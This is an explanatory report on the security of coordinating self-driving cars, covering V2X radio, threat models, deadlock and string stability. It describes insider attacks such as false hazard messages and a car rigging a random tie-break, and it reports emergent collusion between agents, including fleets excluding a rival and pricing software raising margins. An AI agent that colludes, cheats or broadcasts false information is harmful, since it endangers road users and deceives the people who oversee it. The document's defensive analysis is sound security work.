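# The security of autonomous systems that coordinate with each other, with self-driving cars as the main case

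## What does coordination between self-driving cars involve, and what would make it secure?

A self-driving car is an autonomous agent, meaning a system that senses, decides and acts without a human choosing each action. Two or more autonomous agents that affect one another, through messages or a shared environment, form a multi-agent system. Coordination is how they decide which goes first, which waits and how much room each leaves for the others. Human drivers coordinate through road rules, habit and occasional hand signals. When most vehicles on a street are self-driving, they have to coordinate with each other, and this can fail even if each car drives well when tested alone.

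One such street might have a four-way junction without traffic lights. A little further on, roadworks leave a passage wide enough for only one car, so traffic from the two ends has to alternate. A pole at the junction carries a roadside unit, a radio that alerts approaching vehicles to the roadworks. Nearly every vehicle is a robotaxi owned by one of three companies that compete for passengers and keep their software private. A few people still drive their own cars, and pedestrians and cyclists also use the street.

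Few if any cities have a street like this yet, but rival fleets already share the roads in Austin, Texas, where Tesla and Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo both operate. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's cars drove more miles there than Waymo's in one week. Nationally, Waymo still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

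### How the cars affect one another

The oldest way for cars to coordinate is by watching each other. Suppose two cars from different companies reach the narrow passage from opposite ends. Each car detects the other with its sensors, estimates its speed, predicts its path, and chooses a move, which the other car then observes. If the eastbound car slows down, the westbound car's software may predict that it will wait, and so drive on. If both slow down, both predictions change again. According to Built In, Waymo's system scans its surroundings, finds its own position on a map, predicts how other road users will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. Watching needs no radio or agreement between companies, so it works with human drivers too, but it fails where an obstacle such as a parked van blocks the view.

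V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is radio communication between vehicles, roadside equipment and networks. A car with V2X broadcasts its position, speed and heading several times a second, and it can add a warning when it brakes hard or meets a hazard. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a briefing from the US Department of Transportation, stresses that these messages work without a direct line of sight, and that V2X depends on cars from different makers being able to read each other's messages. A message is only as accurate as the sending car's own measurements. According to the same briefing, some safety uses need a position accurate to within 1.5 metres, enough to tell one lane from the next, and tall buildings can degrade satellite positioning in the dense streets where robotaxis work.

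Cars also affect one another through what they share, even when they exchange no messages. Each company runs a back-end, the central servers that dispatch, update and monitor its fleet, and the cars in each fleet use the same maps and software. If the back-end sends ten cars to the same concert, its decision causes them to meet at the junction. If somebody marks the narrow passage as closed on one company's map, all of that company's cars turn away from it. Each fleet also shares remote assistance, the staff who advise a car from a distance when its software is uncertain. If a hundred cars need the same advice at the same moment, they compete for the same few people. All three companies share some systems, including satellite positioning and the mobile networks.

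Robotaxis in late 2026 depend on watching other road users and on a back-end, without which a ride-hailing service could hardly dispatch cars. The clearest cases of robotaxis that also use V2X messages come from China. Gasgoo's *Baidu Apollo Robotaxi deployed in Changsha offers “considerate” riding experience* describes an early service in which Baidu's cars received traffic-light countdowns and news of roadworks beyond the range of their own sensors. 5GAA, an industry association that promotes cellular V2X, visited Shanghai in 2025, where several operators run commercial or nearly commercial robotaxis. It wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that safe operation depends on highly available connectivity and on V2X that extends what a car can perceive, though this is partly advocacy. The Austin fleets show at least that rival companies can run robotaxis on the same roads without first agreeing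 on a common plan for junctions.

### How far V2X has spread

Two competing families of radio let cars communicate with each other. The older is based on Wi-Fi, and the newer, cellular V2X (C-V2X), is based on mobile-phone standards. C-V2X also has a direct mode, so cars using either kind can communicate without a base station. A car with only one kind cannot exchange messages with a car that has only the other.

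In the United States, roadside equipment came before cars that could use it. The congressional watchdog GAO (2022) found that transport agencies in 38 states held licences for the technology by September 2022, after more than $800 million in federal research grants, but few carmakers had built compatible vehicles. In November 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which manages the spectrum, backed the cellular family with final rules that let C-V2X devices operate without temporary waivers, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025). The Department of Transportation published a national deployment plan in August 2024, but the change of administration put it on hold in 2025, 5GAA reports. Local deployment continues. Atlanta became the first American "Day One Deployment District" in 2025, and a federal grant of $19.6 million to Maricopa County, Arizona, pays for linking 750 physical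 and virtual roadside units to about 400 public transport, emergency and freight vehicles, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

Europe has more equipped cars, most of them sold by Volkswagen. *Information on the deployment of Cooperative ITS in Europe*, from C-Roads, a platform of European states, counted almost one million vehicles and 20,000 kilometres of road with the Wi-Fi-based radio by 2022. Volkswagen announced in October 2025 that it had sold more than two million cars with V2X, according to CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Claims More Than 2 Million Car2X-Equipped Cars In Europe* (2025). A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today put the European total at 2.5 million vehicles, with around 3,000 roadside units. It is still undecided which radio future cars will carry, and 5GAA is exploring how both families of radio could work in neighbouring channels.

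China has the most ambitious government programme, but few cars there are equipped. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports 20 cities with full coverage and more than 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 car models with the radio and a penetration of around 4% in 2025. That is probably a share of new cars, since GII, a seller of market research, gives 2.21%, or about 500,000 vehicles, for factory-fitted passenger cars in 2024. "Full coverage" may be an overstatement. Even if all the roadside units were in those 20 cities, the average would be about 550 per city, and China Daily described Wuhan's pilot in December 2024 as a "thin network" at key intersections and highways.

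Two cars can exchange direct messages only if both have a radio, so when few cars have one, the share of meetings in which they can communicate is even smaller. If 4% of cars have a radio and cars meet at random, both cars have one in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of meetings. At the 25% that TechInsights forecasts for China by 2030, the figure is about 6%. Streets used mostly by robotaxis could overcome this limit quickly, since a company can fit a radio to every car it owns. China's pilot programme for 2024 to 2026 aims to put C-V2X in all pilot vehicles, according to ResearchInChina.

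Most V2X systems to date warn people. USDOT reports that in Wyoming, around 320 trucks and other vehicles received radios and tablets, and more than half of the drivers slowed down after a winter-weather alert. A driver can check the road and decide that an alert is wrong. 5GAA expects automated vehicles to process such information directly, and later to share their planned movements and negotiate manoeuvres, but it adds that the higher levels of automation will take time. Anyone able to send messages to these vehicles would then influence how they drive.

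### Safety and security

Safety means that accidents cause no harm, while security means that no harm comes from an adversary, someone who wants the system to fail or to serve their own purposes. The same event can be a failure of either. If a robotaxi stops in the narrow passage, the queue behind it is equally long whether its battery failed or an intruder told it to stop.

Accidents and attacks call for different reasoning, however. Engineers can estimate how often an accident will happen and accept a risk that is low enough. Suppose a certain pattern of glare confuses a car once in ten million crossings of the junction. That risk may be tolerable if the glare occurs by accident. But an adversary who learns to produce the pattern can do so at every crossing, including at rush hour with an ambulance waiting, which makes the original estimate worthless. Designing cars to be cautious doesn't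 solve the problem either. A car that cannot continue its trip safely enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. This protects the passengers from a collision, but it also lets an attacker block a street by causing cars to stop there.

Security engineers usually sort what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to systems of interacting agents. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can see information. It fails if a listener collects radio broadcasts and works out which passenger visits the clinic by the junction every Tuesday. Integrity means that nobody can alter or corrupt data undetected. It fails if an intruder edits a company's map so that the narrow passage appears to have two lanes. Availability means that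 legitimate users can reach the system when they need it. It fails if an attacker drowns out the roadside unit's warning with radio noise.

Defences can reduce availability too. V2X devices use digital certificates to show that they are genuine, and USDOT lists expired certificates among the persistent problems in American pilot projects because they can hinder normal message processing. Other cars may ignore messages from a genuine car if its certificate has expired.

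A message with integrity in this sense arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, but it can still be false, which matters a great deal in traffic. The damage a false message does depends on who sent it and how many other senders support it.

### Four attackers

A threat model is a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. On the street, we need to protect people's physical safety, the flow of traffic through the junction and the passage, and the record of who went where. Four types of attacker account for most of the threats.

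An outsider is an attacker without valid credentials, who can watch the street, listen to broadcasts, jam the radio, or put an object in front of a car's sensors. Cars that check message signatures should reject any message the outsider makes up. The harm is mostly local, though a jammed junction during an evacuation would be serious.

An insider takes part with valid credentials, for example through a compromised car. Its false messages still carry correct signatures, because a signature proves only which credential was used. The insider can therefore report hard braking that never happened, or claim that the narrow passage is occupied when it is empty. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include corporate competitors and agents that misbehave unintentionally among potential attackers, and both are plausible on a street with three rival companies. A company's fleet would be an insider, for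 instance, if its cars slightly exaggerated their speed so that others gave way.

Colluding insiders can support one another's lies. If one car falsely reports an obstacle in the passage and four others see none, its report looks suspicious, but if three of the five report it, a simple majority vote will accept the lie. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that security engineers commonly treat all compromised participants as though a single powerful adversary controlled them. This assumption can overstate the danger, since real intruders may not know of each other, but a defence that works against such an adversary also works against less coordinated attackers.

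An attacker who controls a shared component can attack cars without sending false messages between them. The possible harm depends on what the component serves. A company's back-end, maps and software updates reach its whole fleet, so a single intrusion could cause a fleet outage. The system that issues V2X credentials serves cars from different companies. An attacker who controlled it could give malicious senders valid credentials or shut legitimate cars out of V2X communication.

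A claim that the street is secure has to specify one of these attackers and one of the things to protect. A useful claim might be that no single insider can cause a collision or keep the passage shut for more than five minutes. A street that meets this standard could still fail against three colluding cars. If an attacker controls one company's software updates, it may be unrealistic to require that company's cars to stay safe, but a standard can still require that the other two companies' cars avoid them and that the ambulance gets through.

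### Multi-agent security

Cryptographers and designers of distributed computer systems studied participants who lie long before this kind of research was called "multi-agent security". That name comes from a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues organised under the title *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety*. The organisers complained that specialists in cyber security, AI and policy had few places to exchange what they knew, and in the workshop's announcement they promised a "blueprint" of the security challenges of a world with many agents.

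Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define multi-agent security as the study of security challenges in multi-agent systems, especially threats that arise or worsen because agents interact, whether by communicating or by changing a shared environment. The definition also covers defences, the design of protocols and environments for secure interaction between agents, how agents interact with people and institutions, and the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination. For example, a car that ignores all radio messages can't be deceived by false ones, but it won't learn about a cyclist hidden behind a van until the cyclist comes into view.

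Their central claim is that security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that each part can be secure while the whole is not. Suppose one company's cars stop for any plausible hazard warning, and another company's cars broadcast a hazard warning whenever they find a stopped vehicle ahead. Both rules are sensible, and each company could test its own cars thoroughly without finding a fault. Together, the rules let one false warning spread down the whole street, because each car that stops can trigger another warning.

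The field does not fit self-driving cars perfectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write mainly about agents that are built on large AI models and converse freely, and they distinguish their work from older research on networked machines with fixed controllers. V2X cars exchange short messages in a fixed format, which leaves much less room for hidden meanings. But the cars do have separate owners, private information and a shared physical space, and a false warning can spread among them even without free conversation.

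## How does coordination between machines differ from coordination between human drivers?

Human drivers also share a small space with strangers whose plans they can't see, and they usually coordinate within seconds. They start from formal rules, such as giving way to traffic from the right or letting the first car to reach a four-way stop go first. But the rules don't cover every situation, and drivers often get them wrong.

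Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, studied a T-junction where three cars arrive together and German law gives none of them priority. The car from the left is going straight on and must give way to the car from the side road, which is on its right. The car from the side road must give way to the car from the right. That car is turning left across the first car's path, so it must give way to the first car. They showed videos of this situation to 140 people and asked 33 of them who had priority. The answers were wrong 94% of the time, and the most common mistake was to choose the car from the right. Even with a diagram and unlimited time, only 16% of all participants answered correctly.

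Earlier research that Strelau and Deml reviewed found that human drivers settle the order at such junctions mostly by speeding up or slowing down, and less by horn or gesture. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction who has studied self-driving cars for years, lists five elements of this exchange: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers can combine these to make or accept an offer, ask for something or show urgency. For example, a driver who slows early and leaves a wide gap is offering the other driver the first turn.

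Human drivers also rely on local custom. On Californian freeways, a police car sometimes weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by this after moving to the state, but still slowing down and staying behind the police car. When two drivers misunderstand each other, they can notice the misunderstanding and repair it on the spot. For example, if both start to go and then brake, one waves the other through.

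### What Brown and colleagues saw on video

Companies keep most of their driving data private, so Brown began with videos that owners and passengers had posted on YouTube. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes an early collection of 93. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver, and nine showed Google's self-driving cars. The cars mostly behaved well. In one failure, a human driver took the gap between two automated cars as an invitation to merge, though the software was only keeping a safe distance. In another, a Google car crept into a four-way stop to show that it was about to go, but it moved too little for the other driver to notice.

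Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen then analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos in "The Halting Problem", which the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises. The cars' main difficulty was knowing when to give way and when to drive on. In one video, a family of four is standing at the kerb, and the parents wave an approaching car on. The car stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they step into the road, it starts moving, and they jump back. Brown later wrote that the most common reaction to an unusual situation in these recordings was to halt, even when another driver was a little slow at a four-way stop or a traffic cone was slightly out of place.

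More recently, Brown filmed self-driving cars in the United States, while Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode on self-driving shuttle buses and filmed how people reacted to them. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the cars Brown filmed took a long time to decide at four-way stops. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and then stopped again, which left the other driver unsure what they would do. Pelikan objects to stopping as a safe default, arguing that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other people still have to interpret a stopped vehicle, and they may do so wrongly.

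These studies are good evidence of how coordination fails but not of how often it fails, since people upload the videos they find interesting and the researchers looked for moments of trouble. The cars have also changed. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop in San Francisco that didn't hesitate but accelerated alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

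### Seven differences

Some differences between machines and human drivers come from skill, which may improve. Others come from how companies build and run fleets, and each of these has both a benefit and a drawback.

| | How machines differ | What this gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Software can start braking sooner than a person, and it doesn't get tired. | At 50 km/h, each second saved is 14 metres. | A false detection can cause hard braking before anyone has time to question it. |
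| Explicit messages | Cars with V2X radio can send exact positions and, in future, plans. | Cars can coordinate around a blind corner. | A message can be false, whereas a car that visibly rolls forward really is moving. |
| Identical copies | Every car in a fleet can run the same software. | Cars can predict others in their own fleet well. | All of them can make the same mistake at once. |
| Commitment | Software can follow a rule every time. | Others can rely on the rule. | People who learn that a car always yields can push in front of it. |
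| Variety | A fleet contains few unusual drivers. | It has no drunk or reckless ones. | It may have nobody bold enough to end a standoff, and a trick that works on one car may work on all. |
| Legibility | A pause or a gap may not signal any intention. | Engineers can check the car's records afterwards. | People on the street misread the car. |
| Accountability | One company answers for thousands of cars. | A regulator can demand one correction for all of them. | Nobody in the car can explain or apologise at the time. |

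Waymo's recall of November 2026 shows a benefit and a risk of running identical software in every car. According to Hogan, the recall covered trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand, and the remedy was a software update. No authority could retrain thousands of human drivers that way. But until the update, every car in the fleet had the same weakness. This made a common-cause failure possible, in which many units fail at once because of something they share.

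### Breaking a tie

Suppose two cars with identical software reach the narrow passage from opposite ends at the same moment. If both always wait for the other to go first, they wait forever, which is a simple case of deadlock. Adding a rule to go after three seconds doesn't help, because both cars then set off together, detect each other, stop, and start waiting again. The two cars will keep making the same move at the same time as long as they run the same software, their situations look the same, and nothing is random.

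One way out is to add chance. Suppose *n* cars are waiting, and in each round every car goes with probability *p*. For one particular car to go alone, it has to go and the other *n* − 1 cars have to stay, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* cars could be the lucky one, so the probability that exactly one goes is

*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

The chance that exactly one of *n* cars goes in a round, when each goes with probability *p*, is highest at *p* = 1/*n*. It is 0.5 for two cars and 0.42 for four. Two cars need two rounds on average before one gets through. Clearing four cars takes 7.6 rounds on average, even if the cars adjust *p* as their number falls, compared with four rounds if they had an agreed order. With two cars, both go and have to brake in half of the failed rounds.

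Real cars are rarely in a perfect tie, because one usually arrives slightly earlier. But if the difference is smaller than their measurement error, each car may conclude that the other came first, or each may conclude that it came first itself. A standoff can also have more complicated causes. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reported on three Waymos that blocked one another after two of them had bumped slightly.

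A priority rule breaks the tie if it depends on something that differs between the cars. For example, the city could give eastbound traffic priority in the narrow passage. If the cars can exchange messages, each could instead broadcast a random number between one and a million, and the car with the higher number would go first. Two cars would tie only once in a million meetings on average.

An insider can cheat by sending 1,000,000 every time. It would then practically always go first, instead of half the time against one honest car or a quarter of the time among four cars. The honest cars can't tell from a single high number that the sender cheated. If a second car cheats the same way, the tie returns. A more hostile insider could win the draw and then stay put, and the honest cars would wait for as long as they respected the result.

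Rules that use visible facts, such as the direction a car comes from, are harder to cheat, but they may not settle every case, as the German T-junction shows. Strelau and Deml recommend that a self-driving car coming from the right at that junction go first, rolling forward slowly to show its intention, because human drivers most often expect that car to go. They warn against flashing the headlights, since the wrong driver may respond.

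### Conventions that fail with strangers

Engineers can let a driving program learn some of its rules through self-play, in which it practises in simulation with copies of itself. The copies often develop conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work because everyone shares them, like driving on the right. A convention that works within one company's fleet can fail when the fleet meets another company's cars.

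In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which separately developed agents have to cooperate at their first meeting without having agreed on anything beforehand. One of their examples is cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and receive its reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and one gives 0.9. A program that trains with its own copies will settle on one of the nine, since each is worth more. A stranger's program will probably have settled on a different one, so together they can expect only about 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, which each can single out because its reward is different.

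The proposed remedy, other-play, changes how the program trains. Let *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) be the average score when the first player follows policy *π*₁ and the second follows *π*₂. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-play searches for the pair with the highest average *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)), where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same score. A program can't raise its score by always choosing the third lever if the third lever is a different one for its partner each time.

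Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from each other. Programs trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own copies, but 2.52 with separately trained versions. One program might use a colour hint as a signal to discard the first card, while its partner took it as a signal to play the second. Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with another training aid. Other-play also seemed to help programs play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play one.

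Something similar could happen at the junction. One company's cars might learn to edge forward to signal that they are about to go, while another's edge forward only to see better before waiting. This causes no trouble within either fleet, but when the two meet, the second company's car edges forward, the first company's car treats this as a claim to the turn and stops, and neither goes. Traffic law settles the biggest choice of this kind, which side to drive on, but it doesn't fix how far a car should edge forward or how long it can pause before giving up its turn. Avoiding conventions altogether is not a full solution. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid them fail to coordinate with partners that use them, as human drivers certainly do.

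*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated cars that learned by driving among copies of themselves, rewarded only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. The trained cars collided in 1.0% of tests among their own copies and in 2.7% of tests among replays of recorded human traffic. Some collisions with the replayed cars were unavoidable because those cars couldn't react. The trained cars caused collisions in 2.1% of the replay tests, and this rate fell to 0.7% when training also used 30 minutes of human driving to steer them towards human habits.

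Rival fleets may be compatible today because every company's cars have to adapt to the habits of the same human drivers. If so, the fleets could become less compatible as human drivers become rarer.

The evidence on clashing conventions is mixed. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five separately trained versions of a driving program drove about as well alongside one another as alongside copies of themselves. All five came from the same training method, though, so the result may not extend to cars from competing companies, which use different methods and pursue different goals.

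The newest results also show machines coordinating with unfamiliar partners, though only in games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write programs that would cooperate with unknown partners. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with separately trained versions. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. When Fable's programs for the card game Hanabi played with a bot that follows human players' conventions, they averaged 14.87 without a description of those conventions and 20.25 with one, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with its own copy. Carmakers could similarly publish how their cars signal, wait and take turns. Chirra and colleagues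 caution that results in their games are not evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

### Better coordination or less repair?

The case for machines is strongest when they deal with one another. People misjudge who has priority, as the German experiment shows, and every driver has to learn separately, whereas simulated cars can practise far more than any person could. *CounterPlay* (2026) notes that a system called Gigaflow learned robust and natural-looking driving from 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites its developers' report of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, cars guided by 30 hours of human driving had a collision rate of 0.0% (to one decimal place) with copies of themselves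 and 1.4% among replayed human traffic.

Coordination is harder on a street with some human drivers. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) simulated streets with different shares of self-driving cars, using recorded driving to set how closely each kind of car follows the one ahead. A higher share of self-driving cars increased the flow of traffic at medium and high speeds but reduced it at low speed. The result also depended on whether the self-driving cars bunched together or were spread among human drivers. The simulated cars exchanged no messages, and doing so might have improved the flow. Even so, self-driving cars would probably help least on a slow street with a junction and roadworks.

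The case against machines is that they lack human drivers' ability to resolve a standoff after avoiding a collision. Sisask and colleagues trained driving programs by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in another simulator, where separate software controlled the surrounding traffic. Sometimes their car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Their car and the approaching vehicle both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. Human drivers would probably gesture to each other, and one would reverse. A robotaxi can ask remote assistance for advice, but that takes longer than gesturing.

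Machines may eventually be able to repair failures of coordination. Chirra and colleagues found that some of the programs in their games detected when a partner departed from a convention and changed their behaviour to establish a new one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives agents a signal of shared attention, a little like eye contact between drivers, that can settle a choice between otherwise identical options. Both methods would still need testing among cars from different makers, where a wrong guess about the partner can cause a crash.

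Repair also creates a security risk, because a gesture doesn't prove who made it or what authority they have. Hogan asks what should happen if somebody who isn't a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. A human driver can look for a uniform or a patrol car and refuse if the scene seems wrong. Software that obeys hand signals more readily will cope better when traffic lights fail, but it also lets anyone at the kerb direct the car unless it can make the same checks.

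## How can a street of self-driving cars fail when nobody attacks it?

A company tests its self-driving car among other vehicles, real or simulated, and the result depends on how those vehicles drive. On a street of robotaxis, many of the other vehicles are rival companies' self-driving cars, whose behaviour the tests may not have covered. Every car can therefore pass its own tests while the street as a whole fails. Safety, like security, is non-compositional. As *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) puts it, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The paper is about software agents that a single organisation sets up and controls, so the problem doesn't depend on rivalry, and a street with only one robotaxi company could fail too.

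The street can become dangerous, for example if a gentle slowdown grows from car to car until one of them has to brake hard. It can also become blocked if every car at a junction waits for another. This injures nobody directly, but it can hold up an ambulance.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and it usually harms a third party.

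Two robotaxis trying to let an ambulance through may block it if one pulls over to the right and the other to the left. Hammond and colleagues simulated this kind of miscoordination with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one copy on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers partly built in this result by teaching the models opposite rules, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. But the experiment shows that two agents can each follow a correct local rule and still block an ambulance.

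Conflict could arise when a concert ends near the junction. Each company wants its cars to reach the door first, so together the three send more cars than the kerb can hold. The queue of empty robotaxis stretches back into the junction, and everyone waits longer. All three would do better if each sent fewer cars, but a company that did so alone would lose passengers to the other two.

Collusion might look like good driving at first. Suppose the cars of two companies learn that they get through the narrow passage sooner if they let each other in but close the gap when the third company's cars are waiting. Nobody programmed the cars to do this, and the two companies may not know about it. The closest real evidence concerns prices. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations.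 Robotaxi companies could set their fares with similar software.

Better software should help most with miscoordination, since agents with the same goal can usually agree on a plan if they communicate well. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their own goals.

### Deadlock and livelock

In a deadlock, each agent waits for another, so none can move. Computer scientists traditionally list four conditions for it, which they worked out for programs that compete for resources such as memory. To apply them to the junction, we can divide it into four squares, one at each corner. Four cars arrive together, one from each direction, all going straight on. Traffic keeps to the right, so the northbound car enters the south-east square and next needs the north-east one, where the westbound car is.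 The westbound car needs the north-west square, where the southbound car is. The southbound car needs the south-west square, where the eastbound car is waiting for the northbound car to leave the south-east one.

| Condition | In the junction | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one car fits in each square. | Build a bridge or an underpass. |
| Hold and wait | Each car keeps its square while it waits for the next. | Let a car enter only when its whole route and its exit are free. |
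| No forced release | Nobody can take a square from the car in it, and the queues behind stop the cars from reversing. | Keep enough space behind each car for it to reverse. |
| Circular wait | The chain of waiting cars closes on itself. | Admit no more than three cars at a time. |

A deadlock requires all four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. For example, if the junction admits only three cars, one square is always empty. The car that needs this square can move into it and then leave, provided its exit is clear. Human drivers learn not to enter a junction they can't leave, which is a rule against holding one square while waiting for another.

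Just two cars can deadlock the narrow passage. If they meet in the middle, each occupies the half that the other needs, and neither can reverse once a queue has formed behind it.

A central controller that reserves space for cars can also create deadlocks. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes one involving two cars in the same lane. The controller refuses the front car because that car's route crosses the route of an already approved car. It then approves the rear car, whose route crosses no other car's. The rear car can't use its reservation because the front car is in the way. If the front car needs the reserved space, neither can go. The paper proposes a control scheme and argues that it avoids both this deadlock and the four-car one.

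A deadlock can even happen while the junction is empty. *A-DRIVE* (2022) considers cars that follow a first-come, first-served rule and arrive at nearly the same time. Each car calculates that another came first, so they all wait at their stop lines. The paper proposes a way for the cars to detect the deadlock and recover from it, using messages if all of them have radios and their own sensors otherwise.

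In a livelock, by contrast, the cars keep moving or changing their plans but make no progress. For example, two identical cars may keep setting off at the same time and stopping for each other. A livelock can also spread over several streets. If the back-ends detect a queue on the street, they may send their cars to a parallel road. When that road fills up, they send the cars back, and the cycle repeats.

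An alarm that goes off when a car has stood still for two minutes would detect a deadlock but miss a livelock, in which the cars never stand still for long. To detect both, an operator has to check whether each car is getting closer to its destination.

### Small disturbances that grow

Cars can also fail together while each keeps a safe distance from the one ahead. Suppose the first car in a line slows down slightly and then speeds up again. The second car responds late, so it may have to slow down more than the first did, and the third more than the second. A line of cars has string stability if such a disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line.

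Engineers test for string stability by measuring the gain, which is the size of one car's speed change divided by the size of the speed change in the car ahead. The gain depends on the frequency at which the speed rises and falls. A line of cars is string stable if the gain from one car to the next never exceeds 1 at any frequency.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, derive the condition for a simple model in which a car's target speed depends on the gap ahead of it. Let *T* be the time gap the car tries to keep, and *τ* its relaxation time, roughly how long it takes to adjust to a new target speed. If the speed of the car ahead oscillates with angular frequency *ω*, which is higher for quicker oscillations, the gain in this model works out as

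1 / √((1 − *Tτω*²)² + *T*²*ω*²).

The gain stays at or below 1 for every *ω* only if *T* is at least 2*τ*. But a single car following a leader that drives at constant speed settles at the right distance for any positive *T* and *τ*. A company could therefore show that each of its cars follows a steady leader well, even though a long line of the same cars is unstable.

For example, suppose each car has a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a relaxation time of 1.3 seconds. The line is unstable, since stability would require a time gap of 2.6 seconds, and its worst gain is about 1.1. If the first car slows by 3 km/h, the next slows by 3.3 km/h, a difference that a test with two cars could easily miss. After 20 following cars, the disturbance is 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as large, so the last car slows by 20 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, it would slow by less than half a kilometre per hour.

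The best field evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 models from two makers for more than 1,200 miles, fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, and found all seven unstable. They then had seven identical cars follow a lead car that changed its speed by 6 mph. The change grew to 25 mph by the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off. Korbmacher and colleagues, citing the later journal version, give 19 mph. The two figures imply average gains per car of about 1.23 and 1.18, so these cars amplified the disturbance more than the ones in the example.

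Korbmacher and colleagues review other tests with similar results. A Swedish experiment used five cars from four makers, whose cruise control took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react, and a Hungarian one used ten cars. Both showed instability. In a third test, seven cars travelled almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable. The reviewers attribute the instability to carmakers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond.

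Radio messages between cars can help keep a platoon stable. In an experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues review, a platoon of four cars was unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable with a cooperative version that used these messages. A car that receives a message can start braking before its own sensors detect that the gap is shrinking. The platoon then depends on the messages being true, so an insider can disturb it by sending false ones.

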